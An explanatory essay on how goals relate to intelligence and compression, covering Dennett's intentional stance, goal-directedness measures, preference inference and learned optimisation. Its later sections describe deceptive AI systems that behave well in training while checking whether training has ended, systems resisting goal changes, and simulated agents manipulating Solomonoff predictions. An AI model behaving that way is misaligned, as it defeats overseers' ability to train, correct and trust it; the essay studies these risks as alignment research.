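Intelligence and goals need not be separate parts of an agent. Only in the third agent can a programmer replace the goal while keeping all the agent's knowledge, and even there the goal has to use variables that the agent's model contains. An agent with no variable for grapes can't plan to fetch them. Bostrom's thesis allows for this kind of limit, such as a very simple mind that may be unable to hold a complicated goal.

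Saving resources can also work against keeping the goal separate. Stored values need fewer steps per decision, and value-trained models need fewer bits, but both mix the goal with what the agent has learned. This makes sense for an agent with one permanent job. An agent that has to pursue many goals gains more from a general model and a separately stored goal. With ten possible foods, it could use one model and ten short reward functions instead of learning ten sets of values.

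### Choosing a goal from learned concepts

If a goal has to use the variables in a model, designers could let the model learn first and then choose a goal from the concepts it has formed. Byrnes proposes this for a possible future AI system that learns like a human brain, with a world model that produces thoughts, including plans, and a value function that scores them. Once the system had learned what people mean by "human flourishing", its designers would find the internal activity that represents this concept and set the concept's value very high, perhaps setting all other values to zero.

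Byrnes expects the high value to spread to plans that involve the concept, just as someone who came to love the moon would also like moon posters and space travel more. He calls this alignment plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

*Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) groups this plan with two others: finding a search process inside a trained network and redirecting it to a chosen concept, and giving a language-model agent its goal in words. The essay compares the problem to teaching an alien what kindness is. Examples of kind acts might teach it something slightly different, such as charity. It would be easier to read the alien's mind and say "that!" when it thought of kindness. Rewards supply only a score for each attempt, while learning to predict the world can produce much richer concepts to choose from. A commenter questions how new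 this is, because training with rewards may also work mainly by selecting among concepts the system already has.

The designers could easily pick the wrong concept. Byrnes suggests looking for the activity that occurs when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but that activity might instead represent a person saying those words. He would check by studying when the activity occurs and what it connects to. He is more pessimistic about choosing "being helpful and accepting correction" as the goal. To find that concept, designers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, but its behaviour might look the same if it were pretending.

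Setting the value of everything else to zero also causes trouble. A real agent can't work out from first principles every time why it should recharge its battery, so useful habits need some value of their own. Byrnes would let these habits gradually acquire value from the main goal. The agent might then pursue some of them at the expense of human flourishing, although he hopes the original concept would keep the highest value.

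The intervention also has to come after the system understands the concept to be selected, but before it is both able and willing to resist the change. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* argues that this timing is manageable because large networks have so far learned fairly predictably.

The most serious objection is that the concept may change after the designers have chosen it. As the agent learns more and considers stranger plans, the things it once grouped together as "human flourishing" may turn out to be distinct, as yellow blocks and milk fat did for the robot. Byrnes asks, for example, whether the agent would stop people from modifying themselves because the result no longer matched its idea of a human. He wrote in *My AGI safety research*, at the end of 2025, that the plan had "severe issues" that might not be solvable, and that he particularly disliked its clash with continuous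 learning. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* concedes that meanings can shift whenever any part of a network keeps learning. It favours a simpler goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me", under which people could correct the agent later.

The proposal also works only if the model contains the right concept. The fourth agent had no state for grapes, so even a programmer who could read its model perfectly could not have selected one.

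## Goals as a short description of behaviour

Someone watching the maze from above could predict the behaviour of the lookup table and the planner equally well by assuming that both want the cheese, although nothing in the lookup table represents cheese. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a goal need not be part of the agent. On this view, an agent has a goal if attributing one to it lets an observer predict its behaviour with little computation.

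### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. The design stance assumes it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its experience, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. According to Dennett, anything really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour.

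This seems to include too much, since a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would stay put.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. Suppose Martians could predict people by calculating the path of every particle in their bodies, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They wouldn't need to attribute goals to anyone, so whether people have goals might seem to depend on how clever the observer is.

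Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians could calculate the effect of each one separately, but their method would not group them together as orders for shares.

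He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the phone, says that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a crash at a junction five miles off. To a Martian who didn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

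In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black squares, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the squares and listing the exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong, it needs 900, so describing the squares saves nothing and the pattern is no longer real.

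In his other main example, the shorter description saves computation as well as bits. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking at the chess position and finding a good move. The second method is riskier, because the computer may play badly or stray cells may damage it, but an observer who had to answer quickly would have to use it.

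The trade-off between errors and effort means that two observers can reasonably choose different patterns. Dennett imagines two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behaviour well overall, but each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. It is still an objective fact that both predict her behaviour better than chance.

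Dennett also considers the pattern in people's behaviour well established, but a matching pattern in their brains a plausible guess. He takes the guess seriously because small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity. The brain is finite and fast, so it must use compact general principles of some kind, and human language is the only model of such principles we have.

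### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If both kinds of description are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)],

where M(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M(device) is its probability averaged over all the devices. Both averages allow for mistakes.

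They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. Each device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. Their results, converted to code lengths in bits (the shorter, the better the prediction), were:

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
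| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The direct route to the balloon is about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the simple device description. The slow route also favours the agent description, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would hardly ever have got there. Neither description shortens the record of random moves, which needs about 200 bits under either.

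The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then for a different one. Describing its movement took 93 bits when it was treated as a device, 133 as an agent with a single goal, and 44 as an agent that occasionally changes its goal.

An agent in this sense does not have to plan. Orseau and colleagues cite the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without search. A description of its workings would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

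The method has a problem if a device can be any computer program. One such program takes a goal and calculates the best actions for it, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that planning program. Counting running time would weaken this limit, because the device's planning time would count against it. But the same planning would not count against the agent description, so almost everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising long goals twice as heavily to compensate. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows that whether something is classed as an agent depends partly on how the observer counts computation.

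### Measuring a mouse's goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

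Suppose the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The observer needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave, without assuming that it is perfect. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy chooses action d with a probability proportional to

exp(β · U(d)),

where U(d) is the expected value of the action and β says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is ln 2, going towards the cheese has weight 2 and going away has weight 1/2, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. This is the best fit to the mouse. An observer who uses it needs an average of 0.72 bits to record each move, compared with 1 bit for random guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses).

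The same calculation for other mice shows how much depends on the goal the observer tests:

| Mouse | Score for a goal about cheese | Score for a goal about being left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but the basic score only reflects how unlikely the mouse is to get its results by accident.

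If the goal can refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about.

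They also tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Scores fell as agents acted more randomly. When the researchers enlarged the target area, even optimal agents scored lower for the official goal, since success became easier. But searching over possible goals still gave a high score, because the agents always went to the nearest target squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward the researchers had set.

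Means can also look like ends. If an agent's actions affect the final result only through some intermediate result, the agent scores at least as highly for the intermediate result as for the final one. A mouse that has to press a lever to get cheese will therefore look at least as interested in the lever as in the cheese. This helps an observer who can't wait for the final result, but makes it harder to tell what the mouse would do if the lever stopped working.

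*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The table supports a limited form of this conclusion. The score is a definite number once an observer has chosen the variables and possible goals, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which ones to choose. The paper also finds that looking for goals inside a system raises the problem of deciding what counts as a goal.

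### One policy, many goals

An observer may want to know what a person's goal is in order to help them achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Since people make mistakes, it also has to infer how they turn a reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this second part the planner. If planner p turns reward function R into policy π, they write

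p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

The first step of their argument is that any reward function fits any policy. For every R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. The mouse that always goes to the cheese fits all of these descriptions:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
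|---|---|
| Cheese | Picks the best action |
| No cheese | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing | Goes to the cheese regardless |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

Occam's razor would favour the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The second step shows why this fails. Suppose the first row is the intended explanation. A short instruction to run its planner on its reward function produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the third or fourth row. Therefore

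K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(intended pair) + c,

where c is the length of these instructions. The second row is about as short as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Occam's razor therefore can't favour the intended explanation by more than a few bits, and can't reliably tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is to conjecture that the intended explanation of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is about everything. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would need figures for countless effects like this. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change with the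 order of the questions. This suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine these judgements, so including them makes the description longer. If they add even 50 bits, a simplicity prior favours a degenerate explanation by a factor of about 10^15.

The result assumes a programming language in which those instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair, but they would already have to know which pair was right.

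Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem showing that if any reward function is possible, then whatever an AI system does, there is a reward function for which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Richens and colleagues could extract a world model from an agent's choices because they set the agent's goals themselves, which an observer trying to infer a person's goals can't do.

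### Assumptions about the planner

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These assumptions include a view of what counts as acting reasonably, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. They suggest looking for the smallest set an AI system would need.

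A common assumption is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes, as in the observer's model of the 80 per cent mouse. This rules out the second row of the table if β must be positive, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. If someone who wants to eat less sugar gives in and buys cake 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives cake a value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than the alternative's. Researchers have modelled particular weaknesses, such as impatience and short-sighted planning. Another method starts with the random-mistakes model and learns a more complicated planner that stays close to it.

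The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence offers a more general assumption, that people are good at getting what they want. Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, use a simplified version of it. The intelligence of policy π with respect to a utility function U, which scores outcomes, is

g(π | U) = log2(1 / probability that a random policy does at least as well).

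This is Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes. The mouse has four deterministic policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left and always go right. If it wants cheese, only one of the four does at least as well as going to the cheese, so g is log2(4), or 2 bits. If it wants to avoid cheese, or wants nothing, all four do, so g is 0.

Gillen and colleagues then give each possible utility function a probability proportional to

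2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

A simple goal that the person pursues successfully therefore gets the most weight. If the person occasionally acts against a goal, the observer could add an exception to it. An exception that takes 30 bits to write is worth adding only if it raises g by more than 30. Otherwise the behaviour counts as a mistake. The formula rules out the second and third rows of the table, but a goal that copies the person's behaviour exactly can still score well on g. Only its length counts against it, so the result depends on how the formula balances length against success. Gillen and colleagues expect that researchers would have to find the right balance by testing it on simpler agents.

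They would apply this formula to everything an AI system's world model predicts about a person, and have the system plan with the resulting utility function. Nobody yet knows how to find the person's policy in a neural network's model. The search might also pick out chess programs or evolution, which may have simpler goals and pursue them more successfully than people do. People may be so bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse that the best-scoring goal is one they would reject.

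### Utility as description length

Goals are related to compression in a second way, which concerns descriptions of the world instead of descriptions of the agent. Wentworth works this out in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Suppose an agent's action a leads to world state x with probability P1(x | a), and u(x) is the utility of that state. We can turn the utilities into a second set of probabilities,

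P2(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(u(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal code for P2 gives state x a length of

ln(1/P2(x)) = ln Z − u(x).

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. Averaging over the states the action might lead to gives

expected length = ln Z − E[u(x) | a].

Z doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest expected utility is always the one with the shortest expected description under P2.

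For example, suppose cheese has a utility of 2, grapes 1 and nothing 0. If we use powers of 2 instead of exp, so that lengths are in bits, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and Z is 7. The code lengths are 0.81 bits for cheese, 1.81 for grapes and 2.81 for nothing. A risky route that leads to cheese 60 per cent of the time and otherwise to nothing has an expected utility of 1.2 and an expected length of 1.61 bits. A safe route to the grapes has a utility of 1 and a length of 1.81 bits, so the risky route is better by both measures.

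The expected length is also the sum of two terms,

expected length = H(P1) + D(P1 ‖ P2),

where H is the entropy of the result and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the code is for P2 instead of P1. For the risky route these are 0.97 and 0.64 bits, and for the safe route 0 and 1.81. In this sense, an agent that maximises expected utility tries to make the world both predictable and similar to P2. Someone building a house, for instance, is turning a pile of timber, which P2 considers unlikely, into a house, which P2 considers likely.

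P2 describes what the agent wants to happen, not what it expects. This avoids an old puzzle, that an agent which only tries to make its observations predictable should apparently sit in a dark room. If an agent wants cheese, the dark room is improbable under its P2 and so has a long code.

The identity works for any utility function over a finite set of states, so it doesn't narrow down which goals an agent might have. It also doesn't determine a unique P2, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number changes the code lengths but not the agent's choices. With infinitely many states, the sum Z may be infinite, for example if every extra paperclip adds one unit of utility. P2 is then not an ordinary probability distribution, although differences between code lengths are still well defined.

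A state with a short code need not be simple, because P2 can assign its shortest code to a state containing an elaborate cathedral. The agent also need not calculate code lengths, since the identity holds equally for a lookup table that happens to choose the best actions.

The two links between goals and compression coincide when an agent usually succeeds. If the mouse always gets the cheese, an observer who codes the results with P2 needs 0.81 bits per result, compared with 1.58 for an observer who treats all three results as equally likely. Multiplying the utilities by 3 lowers the 0.81 bits to 0.19. Like β in MacDermott and colleagues' formula, the multiplier represents how strongly the observer expects the agent to get what it wants.

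### Planning as inference run backwards

In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis used this identity to compare planning with inference. Someone who sees a news article can infer that a journalist wrote it, that witnesses spoke to the journalist, and that some event led to their accounts. This reasoning works back from an observation to its causes. A planner also works back from effects to causes, but starts from a result it wants. It works out what would cause that result, then what would cause that, until it reaches an action it can take now.

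If P2 represents the goal, both processes pass probabilities backwards through a network of causes. Ruthenis pictures an ideal agent as a pair of mirrors, one reflecting the past that produced its observations and the other the future it wants to produce. Between the two, the agent predicts forwards to allow for what will happen while it is thinking.

Ruthenis hopes this comparison will let researchers turn results about inference into results about planning. For example, one method compresses an observation as far as possible while keeping everything it reveals about some hidden cause. A planner has a similar problem. It can imagine a whole world it would like but can affect the real one only through its actions, so it has to compress the imagined world into a plan.

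The comparison isn't exact. Suppose a mouse picks one of two doors at random, with cheese behind both. Door A opens 80 per cent of the time and door B opens 20 per cent. If we learn that the mouse got the cheese, we can infer an 80 per cent chance that it chose door A, whereas a planner would choose door A every time. We can also infer that the mouse's door opened, but a planner can't assume that its door will open just because it wants the cheese.

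Working backwards can also take much more computation than working forwards, as it did for the networks trained on Rule 30. No agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, so Ruthenis treats real agents as approximations. Ruthenis was unsure whether the whole picture was insightful or misleading. One reader replied that a rough answer is often enough for an agent that can check its progress and correct its course.

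## Does pressure for cheapness produce search with its own target?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does not qualify, because nothing inside it searches for ways to keep water in the bottle, even though an observer could describe that as its goal. Training does qualify, because it searches for network weights that score well on an objective the programmers chose. The trained network may or may not be an optimiser too. If it is, it is called an inner optimiser (or mesa-optimizer), and its objective may differ from the programmers' objective.

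"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, it scores equally well whether it looks for doors or for red things. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, an agent that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure for simplicity could produce systems that search for ways to achieve a target of their own. Training favours simple solutions, and if tasks vary enough, a procedure that searches for good actions has a shorter description than a list of them. Training should therefore tend to produce search. But training scores only what the system does, so the system can learn a simpler target that earns the same score instead of the intended one. They presented this as a hypothesis about future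 systems and said the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous inner optimisers.

### What kind of simplicity networks favour

There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, and that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. The bias weakens in networks set up to behave more chaotically. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that the bias is so extreme in transformers that they fail to learn on some specially constructed noisy data sets. It also reports that networks with specially designed components can favour complex functions instead.

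The argument for search needs a particular kind of simplicity, namely a short program. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. Many developers use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat shows that the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute a function f grows in proportion to

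K(f) / log2 K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. A million-bit program would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights, because each weight's position in the network can store about 20 bits.

The theorem describes the best possible network, not the one that training finds. Musat also considered very wide networks with weights drawn independently at random. Either almost none of them had small weights, or almost none ever produced output, so the result doesn't show that random networks follow Solomonoff's weighting of programs.

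Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, reaches a different conclusion for ResNets, a common type of network without loops. Keeping a certain measure of their weights small is nearly equivalent to finding the smallest circuit of logic gates that fits the data. A program can repeat one instruction a million times with almost no added length, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Circuit size therefore grows with the amount of computation as well as the length of the description, so a preference for small circuits favors search less than a preference for short programs does.

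So the first premise holds, but in a form that may not support the second. That premise fits looped networks better, and Musat notes that these are becoming more widely used. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps before answering can also, in principle, run any program.

### When search is shorter than a list

Suppose a system receives a map of a maze with 10,000 junctions and has to output a route. Listing a left or right turn for every junction takes 10,000 bits, while a general program for solving mazes might take 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues point out that strong enough pressure for short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze.

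They also give a formula for varied tasks. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on a search procedure that contributes x bits to every task, and divide the rest among the tasks as ready-made responses. Each task then gets

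(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is x/10. Ready-made responses provide 200 bits per task when there are 5 tasks and 20 when there are 50, while search can provide at most 100 in either case. The two break even at 10 tasks.

Thane Ruthenis's essay *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* describes a hypothetical agent that has to play 1,000 games with different rules. It could learn a set of rules of thumb for each game and a way to choose the right set. If each set takes a million bits, the 1,000 sets take a billion. A procedure that works out good moves from any game's rules could be far shorter, and it might play a new game without more training.

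Ruthenis thinks the real world resembles this collection of games. Chemistry, psychology and geopolitics all depend on physics, but each needs its own models and methods. Someone working on a hard problem keeps discovering new levels of structure, so nobody can list all the rules in advance. An agent has to build new models as it goes, and Ruthenis argues that an agent without an internal goal can't tell whether it is doing well under unfamiliar rules. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an inner optimiser, and that preventing this would require vastly more computation or data.

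One weakness of the argument is that search and long lists aren't the only options. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, but the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster level against people without built-in search, mostly in positions it had never seen. The transformer may do some searching internally, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that heuristics can transfer between situations. The formula rules this out by assuming that every task needs a completely different policy.

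The step from general search to an agent with its own goal is also doubtful. The 1,000 games have different winning conditions, so a procedure that can play them all could take the winning condition as an input, like the maze planner with a separate reward function. A system that searched for whatever the current task required would do as well as one that aimed at success in training, which Ruthenis assumes would be the common target.

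Even if search has the shortest description, training may not find it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that mostly improve performance. A partial search procedure, such as one that generates plans but can't compare them, may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues accept this objection but expect training to find search more easily in larger networks and in networks that can save intermediate results. For some tasks, training could plausibly build search gradually, since looking just one move ahead is already useful in chess.

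### Why the target may be a proxy

Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and programmers reward an agent when the lamp lights. An agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to turn on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it is for the light, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can't use this information to choose between the two agents, because it selects them only by their behavior.

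Many targets may fit the training data equally well, and some are likely to be simpler than the intended one. If a proxy takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the intended target, a simplicity weighting favours it by a factor of about a million. Evolution, for example, selected people's ancestors for reproductive success, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so they would have needed an inborn model of it to care only about spreading their genes.

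Experiments with image classifiers support part of this argument. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour also gave a clue to the answer, and was easier to learn but less reliable than its shape. By the two-part description length principle, a network should use whichever feature minimises

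L(feature) + N · (bits per image),

where L is the cost of describing the feature's use and N is the number of training images. If colour costs 100 bits plus 0.5 per image, and shape costs 2,100 plus 0.3, colour gives the shorter total up to 10,000 images and shape does after that.

The networks did switch from colour to shape as N grew. In a second test, each image also had a watermark that predicted the answer very well, but using it required memorising many patterns. The networks relied on shape with moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. They would then give wrong answers if the watermark later stopped matching the answer, so more data of the same kind doesn't always make a network less likely to rely on a proxy. Across all the tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

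Marty and colleagues estimated L from how much data a network needed to learn each feature by itself, so in their experiments "simple" means "learnable from little data". The networks classified pictures and had no goals. The results show that a simpler feature can displace the intended one, but the same need not be true of an inner optimiser's target.

Designers can rule out some proxies by varying the training, for example by painting the doors different colours or sometimes disconnecting the lamp, but they can only test for proxies they have thought of. Pretraining may help too. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure that a complex feature requires, which makes the feature easier to use. If the same is true of goals, a network that already understands doors would need few extra bits to aim for them. It would also need few to aim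 for red things, so pretraining would reduce the difference in bits between the two goals but wouldn't guarantee that the network aims for doors.

### A penalty on running time

Search tends to make programs short but slow. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics, because training can do the work once so the system doesn't have to repeat it for every decision.

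Penalising computation time makes an inner optimiser less likely to develop, but if one develops anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers their chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain lets a child skip this calculation.

The debate is sharper for deceptive systems, which behave well in training because they expect this to help them pursue a different goal later. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an essay by Evan Hubinger, explains why a preference for short programs might favour such systems. There are many short programs that search powerfully for ways to achieve a simple goal. If a task is complex enough, the shortest program that solves it may be one of these. Most simple goals are not what people want, but an agent with almost any goal could have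 a reason to perform well until training ends. Hubinger cautions that this argument doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning.

Unlike an honest system, a deceptive one has to spend time checking whether it is still in training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, therefore conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. If a system checks whether to perform well and the result is always "yes", someone could make it faster by removing the check.

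### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Hubinger studies the conjecture using minimal circuits, those with the fewest logic gates. Each task is a Markov decision process, with states, actions, a distribution of starting states, transition probabilities and rewards. The test C(π, M) is true if policy π behaves deceptively in task M.

The argument assumes a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a required average reward works by learning. For each task, the circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. It also assumes that on one task, M_bad, this search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one:

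- The new state space contains a separate copy of each task's states.
- The starting state is in a randomly chosen task.
- Within each task, the actions, transitions and rewards are unchanged, and no action leads from one task to another.

The expected reward in the combined task equals the average reward over the original tasks, so the same circuits meet the requirement. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the one that learns, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever it starts in M_bad.

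This is possible because the quickest search may not find the policy that runs fastest. Suppose a search of a million steps finds a policy that takes 100 steps per decision, while finding one that takes 10 steps per decision would require a billion. For 1,000 decisions, the first method takes 1.1 million steps in total and the second just over a billion. Minimising the total therefore selects the slower policy, and 100 steps may be enough for it to check whether training is over.

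Commenters on the essay objected that the proof uses no facts about deception. C could be any property, and the circuit doesn't have to search. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then a single combined task has the same problem. Any evidence for deception therefore has to come from the two assumptions.

One critic doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning for image classification because they can't write a good classifier directly, but a direct classifier would be faster if someone could find it. A circuit for several tasks could identify the task and run a policy already built into it. Hubinger replied that storing answers would make the circuit too large when there are enough tasks. For example, a general method such as gradient descent is probably hard to improve on for finding the minimum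 of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The critic agreed that a lookup table would fail on unlimited inputs, but still expected specialised heuristics to outperform general learning.

The conjecture therefore remains open, but Hubinger's construction gives a reason not to rely on a time penalty alone. The penalty applies to the whole system and may not make the policies that the system finds any faster.

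### Agents inside short hypotheses

Solomonoff induction weights every possible predictor by its length and puts no limit on running time. Christiano argued in 2016 that it is malign, meaning that agents inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

A short program can simulate an entire universe. In a suitable language, the rules of the Game of Life take as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more bytes, and an instruction to read output from one cell another 2. Even a 1,000-byte program would be short compared with the megabyte or more of observations someone might have when making an important decision.

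Intelligent agents in such a universe could realise that Solomonoff induction, if anyone used it, would include their universe as a hypothesis. They could then work out which cells a short program would probably read, and write predictions there for people in another universe. Accurate predictions would give their hypothesis more weight. When those people faced an important decision, the agents could send a false prediction that led them to do what the agents wanted.

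An honest hypothesis might simulate our universe and pick out the data we want to predict, but specifying where those data are could take many bits. The agents can choose to focus on important decisions, so their program doesn't have to specify them. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, and that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a programming language that favours the agents. If these guesses are right, the agents could give important decisions in those universes 10^9 to 10^12 times more weight by ignoring all other cases, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

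Solomonoff induction can lose at most 500 bits in total to an honest 500-bit hypothesis, which limits the damage the agents can do. But it loses only 6.6 bits when it assigns a probability of 1 per cent to what actually happens, so the bound allows about 75 such errors, and the agents might need only one.

### Objections, and the effect of a time limit

A program that predicts accurately and then switches to false predictions seems to need extra bits to describe the switch. Xu replies that the program contains only the simulated universe, and the agents in it decide to switch. Another objection is that the influences of agents with different goals would cancel out. They might not, if one simple universe has most of the weight or if few of the agents care about any particular decision.

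Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer built by intelligent beings, so it needs extra bits to learn this. A hypothesis about agents who target decision makers already includes much of that information. Wyeth still thinks the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because so many conditions have to hold. The agents' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and the agents must care about influencing other universes.

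*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic problem. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could influence its predictions, but they couldn't work out how those predictions will be used. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that approximation would favour fast programs. Simulating a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is an extremely slow way to make a prediction, so the agents couldn't influence the result.

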